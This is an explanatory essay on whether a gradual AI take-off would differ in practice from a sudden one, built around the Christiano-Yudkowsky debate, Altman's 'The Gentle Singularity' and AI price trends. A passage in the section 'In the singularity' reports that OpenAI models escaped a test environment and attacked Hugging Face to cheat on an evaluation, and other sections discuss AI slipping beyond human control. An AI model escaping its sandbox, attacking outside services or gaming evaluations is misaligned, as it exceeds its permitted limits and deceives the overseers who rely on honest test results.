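# Whether a gradual AI singularity would differ in practice from a sudden one

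## What gradual and sudden take-off mean

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to transforming the economy or far exceeding human ability. Many researchers doubt that such a period is coming, and those who expect one disagree about its speed. A gradual take-off would take years or decades, with large visible effects before the fastest phase. A sudden take-off would take between a few days and about a year, with little economic change beforehand. The dispute is much older than OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, took the gradual side in his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity".

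In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves AI so that each improvement comes sooner than the last. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which minds greater than human ones begin to drive events. He thought people's existing models of the world would be useless for prediction beyond that point, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good's argument doesn't specify how long the process would take. A loop whose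 rounds keep getting shorter can still take decades if the first round is long enough, so people who accept the argument may still disagree enormously about the timing.

### Christiano's test

Writers use "slow" and "fast" take-off to mean different things, which has caused a good deal of confusion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition in 2018 based on economic growth. He called a take-off slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before the first two-year one.) *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*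 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) presents both definitions. A five-year transition could be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's, even if the two men agreed on everything that happened during it.

Christiano's version has the advantage of being easy to convert into growth rates. If output grows at a yearly rate g, it doubles in n years when (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1.

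| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years | about 3% | the recent pace |
| 15 years | about 5% | the quickest doubling so far |
| 8 years | about 9% | should precede the first two-year doubling |
| 4 years | about 19% | should precede the first one-year doubling |
| 2 years | about 41% | |
| 1 year | 100% | |

Two hypothetical worlds both start with an output of 100. In the first, output grows by 19 per cent a year, reaches about 200 after four years, and doubles to about 400 in the fifth. In the second, it grows by 3 per cent a year, reaches about 113 after four years, and doubles to about 225 in the fifth. By Christiano's test, the first world has a gradual take-off and the second a sudden one. Both have a year of 100 per cent growth, but people in the first world have already lived through four years of unusually fast growth when it comes.

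Christiano's "slow" take-off is slow only compared with a sudden one. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) lists how long world output has taken to double since antiquity. The quickest doubling listed, which ended in 1977, took 15 years, nearly four times as long as the doubling that Christiano counts as slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, applied Christiano's test to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. He looked for any doubling that was not preceded by one at least a quarter as fast. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another in the six thousand years before that, around the beginning of farming. Records from these periods are sparse, so the exact dates deserve little weight. But by these figures the Industrial Revolution was gradual, and a sudden take-off would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

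The line between gradual and sudden take-off is not sharp. Davidson divides each doubling time by the next, so a 24-year doubling followed by an 8-year doubling gives a ratio of 3. He counts ratios of 4 or more as fast and ratios of 2 or less as slow. His best guess was that the transition would contain a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, which would put it close to the boundary. He gave a better than one-in-five chance to a ratio above 8.

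### Whether nearly-as-good systems come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already arguing for a sudden take-off in 2008, expects the opposite result from Christiano's test. He responded to Christiano's post passage by passage, and the two then debated the question on a chat server (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They agree more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful and weaker systems to exist beforehand, but they disagree about whether the weaker systems will matter.

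Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If both claims hold, the strongest systems will arrive in a world that their predecessors have already transformed. He supports this by arguing that if it is profitable to raise some large sum for a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was profitable for somebody to raise half as much for a system that would only transform it, and to collect the profits in between.

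Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly weaker version comes before a powerful technology, but argues that it need not have nearly as much effect. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical, and nobody got any useful power from it. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. He expected the world economy to grow at around 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, with no period of wild growth first.

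Christiano explains when to expect jumps in his answer on AlphaGo, perhaps the most useful part of the exchange. Hardly anyone had spent much money on computer Go, so one well-funded team could leap ahead. He expected spending on AI as a whole to reach trillions of dollars before the decisive period, and an industry that large leaves few easy improvements for a newcomer to make all at once.

Both men also repeatedly discuss chimpanzees. The human brain is only modestly larger than a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky takes this as proof that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once. Christiano replies that natural selection was not optimizing apes for science, so the ability was within reach for a long time without evolving, whereas AI companies constantly look for usefulness. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay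 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, likens the ape to a firm that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales soar. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy between human evolution and AI, but, as Yudkowsky objected, it doesn't show that progress under commercial pressure will be smooth.

The last disagreement concerns Good's loop. Christiano holds that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He guessed that once machine work rivals human work in a field, the next doubling of its impact would take about a year rather than a few weeks. Yudkowsky compares the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor. A tiny change in that factor can completely change the outcome. Over ten thousand generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks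 the reaction to almost nothing, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000 times. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* raises a fair objection to this comparison. Nothing in AI research obviously corresponds to the neutrons that go missing, and programmers who work faster with an AI assistant are already, in a weak sense, inside the loop. If so, a sudden take-off requires a gap, meaning a range in which better AI brings hardly any extra return, followed by a point at which it brings nearly everything. Other technologies have had such gaps, but anyone who predicts one in AI still needs to give a reason for it.

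Events since 2021 have not settled the matter. Christiano expected enormous visible investment first, and that part is under way. Sarma and colleagues, using 2025 figures, put AI infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. But world output has not yet doubled in anything like four years, so his actual test remains open. The two men managed to bet on only one concrete question, how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave an early win slightly better odds than Christiano did. Williams (2026) recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that an AI system reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, and that in 2022 a panel of forecasters with strong records had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance. This is evidence that progress can exceed expert expectations, but only weak evidence of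 a sudden take-off, since a steady trend that the forecasters had underestimated would produce the same surprise. Christiano himself gave a sudden take-off about one chance in three.

### Two speeds that can come apart

Yudkowsky has another reason, unrelated to how AI develops, to expect little change in growth figures. He observes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining wait is bureaucratic. If the law keeps capable systems out of hospitals and off the roads, AI might improve steadily for years while economic output keeps growing at its old rate. Christiano's test would then classify the take-off as sudden, even though the technology had improved without any jumps.

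Davidson separates the speed at which AI capabilities grow from the speed at which their effects on the world grow. Either can be fast while the other is slow. Suppose driving software went from clumsy to better than any human within one year, but governments took thirty years to license it, one country after another. Lorry driving would decline slowly as a trade despite the sudden advance in the software. Or suppose the software improved a little every year for thirty years, but the law kept it off public roads until it could beat human drivers, then admitted it everywhere at once. Drivers would face a sudden change even though engineers had seen only gradual progress.

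So far, economic effects have more often lagged behind the technology. Electricity took decades to produce a measurable gain in productivity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but research on the Danish labour market cited by Sarma and colleagues found minimal economy-wide effects through early 2024. People who expect faster diffusion argue that far more capable systems could help to install themselves, so these delays would shrink as the systems improved. In that case, the economic take-off would be quicker than the take-off in capabilities.

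World output is also an imprecise measure of what AI can do. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited machine thinking raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as those that go into a house. He therefore measures take-off in two ways. The first is the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. The second is the time it takes world output growth to rise from 5 per cent a year to 20 per cent.

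Even perfectly regular progress can feel like a jump to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal, but the same rate of progress transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

### Four practical questions

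Many people who reject a sudden take-off do so on grounds of pace. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, argues that their best arguments bear on speed and scale and leave the direction of AI standing. If so, it matters a great deal whether speed makes a practical difference, and that breaks down into four questions:

- What happens to prices? Machine thinking may become very cheap while rent and surgery do not.
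- What happens to work, meaning who keeps a job, at what pay, and whether people can move to new work as fast as the old work goes?
- How much time is there to respond, for governments and for everyone else?
- Who ends up with the gains, and who controls the systems?

Whether take-off is gradual or sudden may matter in some areas and not in others, because each area depends on something different. Prices depend on what AI fails to make cheaper, which may be the same at either speed. The effect on work depends on how the speed of take-off compares with the length of a career and the time it takes to learn a trade.

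How much time people have to respond to a take-off depends on how fast institutions move. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If everything sped up equally, they note, history would follow the same course, only faster. But human thought and official timetables don't speed up with technology, so the effect is like living through the century at normal speed while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A ten-year take-off counts as gradual, but it could still leave a legislature far behind.

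A slower take-off may even be harder to control. It gives plenty of warning, but it also lets the technology spread among many competing firms and governments, none of which can steer the outcome alone. A sudden take-off gives almost no warning and could leave a single developer in charge of everything, for good or ill. People who care mostly about having time to prepare might therefore prefer a different pace from people who care mostly about who ends up in control.

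## Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" and the replies to it

In June 2025 Sam Altman posted "The Gentle Singularity" on his personal blog. He opened by declaring that the take-off had started, then spent much of the essay arguing that people would find it easier to live through than they feared. Fortune (2025) took the title as a sign that he belonged in the slow, or at least "slowish", take-off camp. Altman never defines "singularity" or sets out his argument in order, but a reader can reconstruct it from five premises.

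### The argument

Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, commits himself to roughly the following:

1. Intelligence and energy, meaning ideas and the ability to carry them out, have long been the main limits on human progress.
2. Both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, with the cost of intelligence falling towards the cost of electricity.
3. The change will come bit by bit, along one smooth exponential curve.
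4. People can adapt to almost anything, and they take up new tools quickly.
5. The world will grow rich so fast that societies can consider policies they could never consider before, and a new social contract will emerge from gradual changes.

He concludes that living through all this will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman's claims about intelligence and energy establish only that the change will be large. A reader could accept both and still conclude that the 2030s will be terrifying. His conclusion that the change will be manageable depends on two other claims, that it will come in small steps and that people will adapt. He needs both, because small steps wouldn't help people who cannot adapt, and the ability to adapt would be of little use if the change happened overnight.

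Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects that where people fail to adapt, a richer world will be able to "seriously entertain" new policies to help them. He promises rather little, since considering policies falls well short of adopting them. The journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman would name the policies he had in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a long reply on his newsletter, partly excuses Altman because anyone who picks a side in a painful trade-off before events force the choice will be harshly criticized. Mowshowitz also doubts that a social contract would bind anybody in a world with superintelligence. He thinks a very rich society would probably treat its less fortunate members well, but nothing would oblige its elite to do so.

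### What a smooth curve can show

Altman writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He's right about this, and it causes trouble for his conclusion.

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that it reaches 2^n after n years. Whenever someone stops to look, the coming year will add as much as exists already, and the past year added half of what exists. This holds in year 3 and in year 30. Nothing in the shape of the curve marks one year as easier to live through than another. The amounts, however, are very different:

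| Year | Added during the year | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 64 | 128 |
| 8 | 128 | 256 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

Suppose a society can absorb 100 units of change a year, because retraining places are limited and its parliament can pass only so many laws. If change starts at one unit a year and doubles annually, the society copes for seven years, with about a third of its capacity unused in the seventh. Change exceeds that capacity in the eighth year and is five times as much as the society can handle in the tenth. A society ten times as adaptable would reach its limit in the eleventh year, only three years later.

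Slower growth gives a society more time. If the quantity doubles every two years, the first society copes until the seventeenth year. This is a practical advantage of a gradual take-off, but it comes entirely from the slower pace, not from smoothness. A quantity that doubles every month also follows a smooth exponential, and it grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

Altman could answer that people adapt to proportional rather than absolute change. If every doubling feels the same, each year is as bearable as the one before. Some kinds of adaptation seem to work like this. He describes people who marvel at a paragraph written by AI and soon wonder when it will write a novel, and such expectations can probably rise without limit. But a nursing course takes just as long when yearly changes are bigger. His evidence is the period from 2020 to 2025, which would have sounded wild in advance but turned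 out to be quite liveable. The first five years in the table are liveable too, but that isn't evidence that the tenth would be.

Other passages in the essay are hard to reconcile with a gentle pace. Altman raises the possibility of a decade's worth of research being done in a year, or in a month. At the monthly rate, one year would produce 120 years of research at the old pace, roughly the time from the first aeroplanes to the present. He also imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that these robots then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres. He says of both scenarios that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

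Self-improving AI would change the shape of the progress curve as well as the rate of progress. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, whereas in an intelligence explosion each doubling is shorter than the last. If doublings took twelve months, then six, then three, and so on, they would all fit inside two years, unless a physical limit stopped them. Altman discusses faster AI research and robots that build robots only as conditionals, and he calls the AI-assisted research of 2025 a "larval version" of self-improvement, so he isn't predicting a two-year explosion. But he also writes that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off". Anyone who believes that needs a reason to expect the curve to stay smooth, and the only one Altman offers is that it has been smooth so far.

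### Adapting to something more capable

Mowshowitz thanks Altman for publishing his thoughts, then criticizes the essay passage by passage. His main objection is to Altman's optimism about how people will adapt, for which Altman cites the Industrial Revolution as a recent example. When earlier machines took over one kind of work, people moved to other work that machines couldn't do. But Altman also predicts superintelligence, and a system that outdoes people at everything would take the new jobs too.

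Mowshowitz uses the example of chess, where people beat the machines at first. After machines became the stronger players, a human and a machine working together could still beat a machine alone for a while, but eventually the human added nothing. He thinks the same sequence is under way in fields such as medical diagnosis, where a doctor who overrules the AI may already be making the result worse. He also can't make sense of Altman's remark that "the merge happens slowly", because in chess the merged team was a brief stage on the way to machines playing alone.

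He allows one exception, for things that only count if a human does them. People still want to watch two humans play chess without computer help. Altman relies on the same exception when he writes that people care about other people and not very much about machines, which he considers a lasting advantage over AI. The two agree that some work would stay human but disagree about how much, and neither gives an estimate. Chess shows that a human activity can survive after machines can beat every human at it, though one game is limited evidence about an economy.

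Mowshowitz also questions Altman's claim that most people are used to the AI that already exists. Mowshowitz writes about AI constantly, yet he hadn't found the time to work out what OpenAI's o3-pro model could do for him. He thinks people "get used to" new systems mainly by ignoring most of what they offer. If he's right, the calm of 2020 to 2025 is poor evidence of resilience, because much of the change hadn't yet reached anyone.

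In his most reassuring passage, Altman writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did these things in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE, so Altman is in effect predicting that people will be alive in the 2030s, which Mowshowitz hopes is true.

A slower take-off does little to answer the objection about jobs, which concerns what happens if machines eventually overtake people at every kind of work, whether that takes one year or thirty. The slower path would spare workers close to retirement and give everyone else more time to debate what should replace wages.

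### The plan

Near the end of the essay, Altman proposes two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems learn and pursue what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated" with any person, company or country. After that, he trusts society to learn from its mistakes.

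Mowshowitz points out that the first step of Altman's plan is a statement of the problem, with no idea of how to solve it. He also thinks two of Altman's goals conflict. Altman wants systems that act on what humanity collectively wants, and he wants to give individual users a lot of freedom, but a system can't do both when a user wants something that the rest of humanity doesn't. Altman leaves society to decide the limits on that freedom and says that the sooner the conversation starts the better, and Mowshowitz is annoyed that Altman then declines to start it.

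Altman and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether social media feeds are misaligned AI. Altman says they are, because they keep people scrolling against their own long-term preferences. Mowshowitz replies that the feeds are well aligned with the companies that run them, which know how to build feeds that serve users better but choose not to. On his account, technical success at alignment would not settle whose wishes a system serves, and neither would a slow take-off.

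Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, worried that the comparison with social media made alignment sound like a problem of choosing long-term goals over short-term ones. He is most concerned that nobody will be able to align a superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, thought Altman had described the right target but was "wildly optimistic" about hitting it.

The pace could matter a great deal here. In a gradual take-off of the kind Christiano expects, researchers would have years to test their methods on systems nearly as strong as the dangerous ones. This is a better argument for a gentle singularity than the smooth curve, and Altman could have made it. It depends on developers using the time, which Altman takes for granted.

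### Hanson's question about pay

Altman reports that scientists say they are already two or three times as productive as they were before AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, in that case, their wages hadn't doubled or tripled. When someone asked why they should have, Hanson cited supply and demand.

Mowshowitz replied with a list of reasons from o3-pro why pay would lag behind output. Contracts and institutional pay scales hold salaries in place, employers keep part of any gain, and pay depends on what the extra work earns the employer rather than on the amount of work done. The expected result was a pay rise of perhaps 10 per cent, after a delay of years.

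Supply and demand can also give a different answer from Hanson's. A worker's pay depends on how much she produces and what it sells for. If every scientist becomes twice as productive and their number stays the same, twice as much research is for sale, and its price will normally fall. How far it falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. With a constant elasticity e, and pay that tracks the value of output, doubling productivity multiplies pay by 2^(1 − 1/e). At an elasticity of 2, pay rises by about 41 per cent. At 1 it doesn't change, and at 0.5 it halves. Hanson's inference holds if the price of research doesn't change, as it might not if only a few laboratories had the new tools.

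The scientists may also be describing only part of their work. Suppose AI makes writing and coding three times as fast, and these take up 30 per cent of a scientist's week. A week's work then takes her 80 per cent of a week, which makes her 25 per cent more productive, even if she feels three times as fast while using the tool. Altman's figure is also hearsay. Flat wages don't refute it, but Hanson was right to ask where the gains had gone. If output doubles and pay rises by a tenth, most of the benefit has gone to employers, funders or the people who use the research. Altman's new social contract would have to return some of it to workers.

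### The timeline

James Pethokoukis, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, is a much friendlier critic. He writes a newsletter advocating faster economic growth and would be delighted if Altman were right. He is also inclined to believe in a gentle transition, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to reach the market and raise productivity.

But the same history counts against Altman's dates. Writing in 2025, Pethokoukis found signs of a short timeline only in the statements of chief executives and the amount of money going into the industry. He found none in broad economic data, business adoption, or financial and prediction markets. He also reads the essay as an attempt to calm people. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had recently warned of 20 per cent unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17 per cent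 of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56 per cent of experts. Such a motive is a reason to check the essay's predictions, though it doesn't make the essay wrong.

Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. He has since claimed success. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports him telling an Amazon Web Services conference in December that at the start of the year few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics or discover new knowledge. He was promoting his company's products at the time, so his word alone is weak evidence. Mathematics offers better evidence because other people can check a proof, and there the prediction looks right. It was also easy to meet, since Altman never said how important an insight had to be.

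Altman's prediction about robots is for 2027, so it can't be scored yet. He said only that the year "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, so he presumably meant something more versatile, but he didn't say what would count.

Altman has moved close to Pethokoukis's view on the economy. In a podcast interview in August 2026, he said that the industry had been "too ambitious on timelines". After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected rapid upheaval among software businesses, but it didn't come. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, he said this was because the economy has inertia, as people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this because he thought it would make the transition "smoother and slower". Bai (2026) notes in *Altman ammette*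 that Altman didn't say how far the dates had slipped or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong.

Altman argued in the 2025 essay that people cope because they take up new tools quickly, but in the interview he argued that they are safe because they take them up slowly. He admitted that he still copies and pastes between messaging apps, although he has an AI agent that could do it for him. This inertia protects people while it lasts, but it mostly leaves a growing amount of AI capability unused, much as Mowshowitz had suggested. Altman compared the present to smartphones before the iPhone, when nearly all the parts existed and only the right product was missing. If he's right, one good product could put that capability to use and bring several years of delayed change at once.

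### "In the singularity"

Altman went further than he had in the essay in an interview released by the podcast Relentless on 25 July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* also quotes him as saying that this was what he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". He expected it to be "awesome for the world". Elon Musk had been making the same claim since at least January, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity".

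The remark sounded more dramatic than it was because, a few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, asked Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group whether a singularity would look like this. Jackson thought it was at most half of one. The models had crossed a boundary, but they were pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

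Nick Bostrom thought it may be impossible to know when the singularity has been reached. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* relays his comparison with a black hole. Someone who falls in crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and everything seems the same as before. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but he also pointed to a large gap in current systems, which don't keep learning from experience. He compared working with them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

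Altman opened his essay with the same image, writing that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that things were so far less weird than they should be. Bostrom's version shows why the lack of weirdness is little comfort. If crossing the horizon feels like nothing, people who notice nothing strange can't tell whether they have crossed it or what lies further in.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the claim is false. He complains that none of the executives has defined the word, so he tries several definitions himself. If it means technology beyond human control, he says people can still switch the systems off, and he blames mainly greed for their not doing so. If it means people merging with computers, that has not happened. I. J. Good's definition requires a machine far more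 capable than any human, and Marcus lists ten things that AI at the level of the best humans should be able to do, of which he thinks it has managed at most two. He adds that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly rehiring. He doubts the singularity will ever arrive at a single moment, and if it does, he doesn't expect that moment this decade.

Marcus is persuasive about the dramatic definitions of the singularity, but Altman wasn't using one. His essay describes the singularity as a long process during which people remain in charge and daily life looks ordinary, so rehiring and off switches that work are compatible with it. However, almost everything else is compatible with it too. Quiroz-Gutierrez remarks that on this view each new capability could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. If a year with little change also counts, the claim makes no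 testable predictions.

### Altman's later doubts about control

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they called for limits, absent from Altman's earlier essay, on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improve. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Altman's 2025 plan had been to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence as widely as possible. If alignment doesn't guarantee control, solving it would not be enough to make the second step safe.

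Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that both men strongly disagreed with the idea of handing control to AI gradually. Such a handover could be as smooth as the changes described in "The Gentle Singularity", with each step small enough to get used to, and still leave people without control. Altman said he didn't want to be a Labrador. He also said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. In 2025, by contrast, he had offered the previous five years as a reason to stay calm.

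## Falling AI prices and the prices of everything else

In his essay, Altman promises "intelligence too cheap to meter". AI of a given quality has become very cheap, but the best systems cost more to use than before, and most of what households buy takes little thinking to produce.

### What has become cheap

Developers price access to their models per million tokens. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 286-fold drop in 23 months, or roughly 19-fold a year.

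*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI that found token prices falling by a factor of nine to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance.

A price per token can also mislead, because newer models use many more tokens. Reasoning models write out pages of working before they answer, and the customer pays for the working too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on science and mathematics tests. The fall was similar for programming, though they had data on only 19 models. They attribute about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware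 and stiffer competition.

But the cost of running the newest models rose between three- and eighteenfold a year. If the price per token falls to a tenth, but a new model uses forty times as many tokens to reach a score no earlier model could reach, the best available answer costs four times as much as before. Last year's best answer is still much cheaper than it was. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with more expensive runs.

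Customers can therefore pay very different prices for the same task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gave AI agents data-analysis tasks and calculated the cost at October 2026 list prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, while the open model GLM cost at most 5.5 cents, about 150 times less.

Zhu measured the whole market and found a much slower fall. He compared the posted prices of hundreds of models with their capability, estimated from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token of given quality fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval, 10 to 59 per cent). The price of any one named model fell by only 7 per cent a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model, and instead release a better one at a similar price.

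As a result, buyers saw a few sharp price drops with long flat stretches in between, though Altman's smooth curve may fit the long run. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when the index first included new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

The evidence is weakest on the price of a finished job, which is what customers most want to know. Epoch estimated that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold each year since 2023. Zhu published his own per-task result in August 2026 and withdrew it in November. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in summer 2026, and had applied it to every earlier month. His estimates range from a steep fall in price to a steep rise, and cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's figure.

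| What stays fixed | Yearly change in price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One named model | 7% cheaper | Zhu |
| Quality of a token, across the market | about 40% cheaper | Zhu |
| A benchmark score, by the cheapest route | 5 to 10 times cheaper | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A level of performance on tasks, by the cheapest route | about 13 times cheaper | Epoch, cited by Zhu |
| Use of the newest models | 3 to 18 times dearer | Gundlach and colleagues |

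Most of these figures are compatible because they hold different things fixed. It is harder to explain why Zhu found a slower fall in prices than the other researchers when he used a method close to theirs. He tracked only the cheapest model above a given level of capability, and its price fell by 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. His period starts later and his thresholds differ, but nobody has shown that these differences explain the whole gap.

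All the quality estimates also rely on benchmarks, and developers may have trained their models on some of the questions. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall in price to about 30 per cent a year. If models have improved less than their scores suggest, the price of intelligence has fallen more slowly than any of these rates.

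### The price of electricity

Altman forecasts that intelligence will eventually cost little more than electricity, and he puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for about 29,000 queries.

Electricity, however, is a small part of the present cost. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, including its cooling. These round numbers are close to those of recent data-centre chips. Over its life the chip uses about 66,000 kilowatt-hours, worth $6,600, which is less than a fifth of what the owner spends on chip and power together. The present cost also includes the building, the staff, training the next model and the developer's profit.

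Short queries are also unrepresentative of what people now ask AI to do, since an agent may call a model hundreds of times during one job. If the $8.46 cost of an Astra run had all gone to electricity, the run would have used 85 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an average American home uses in three days. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, having a lead agent hand out work to others made a task 1.7 to 4 times as expensive, depending on the group of models.

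Altman's full claim, which applies once machines have automated data centre production, is easier to defend. If robots could make that $30,000 chip for $3,000, electricity would become the larger cost. The forecast therefore depends on robots making chips much more cheaply and on electricity staying cheap.

Altman himself has given a reason to doubt that it will. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why the industry didn't make more chips. Altman answered that it needed "to make more electrons". He expected natural gas to ease the shortage at first, and fusion and solar to take over in the long run. Until they do, the costs of intelligence and electricity could also converge because electricity becomes more expensive. A company that earns a dollar from each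 tenth of a kilowatt-hour it uses for computing can outbid households for the power.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear reactors now supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, and utilities meter all of it. Uranium did turn out to be a minor expense, but the reactors were enormously expensive to build, and customers have been paying for them ever since. AI also has a huge upfront cost and a small cost for each use. So far its sellers have metered it more and more finely, with separate rates for the text a customer sends, the text the model writes and the text it has stored from earlier.

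### Whether spending keeps up

Falling prices are good for buyers, but they only fund more data centres if people buy enough extra computing to raise total spending. For the economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the central question about the AI boom is whether the price elasticity of demand for computing is below, above or about 1. If the elasticity is e and the price falls tenfold, people buy 10^e times as much and spend 10^(e − 1) times as much.

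| Elasticity | Amount bought after a tenfold fall in price | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 times as much | about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | about 32 times as much | about 3 times as much |

Quiggin calls an elasticity of 1 a knife-edge because small differences in elasticity have large effects when the price falls a long way. After a thousandfold fall, an elasticity of 0.9 would halve total spending and an elasticity of 1.1 would double it. He notes that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If super-intelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others unchanged, in which case society would benefit but investors would lose most of the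 money they put into data centres. In November 2026 he found the second outcome slightly more plausible.

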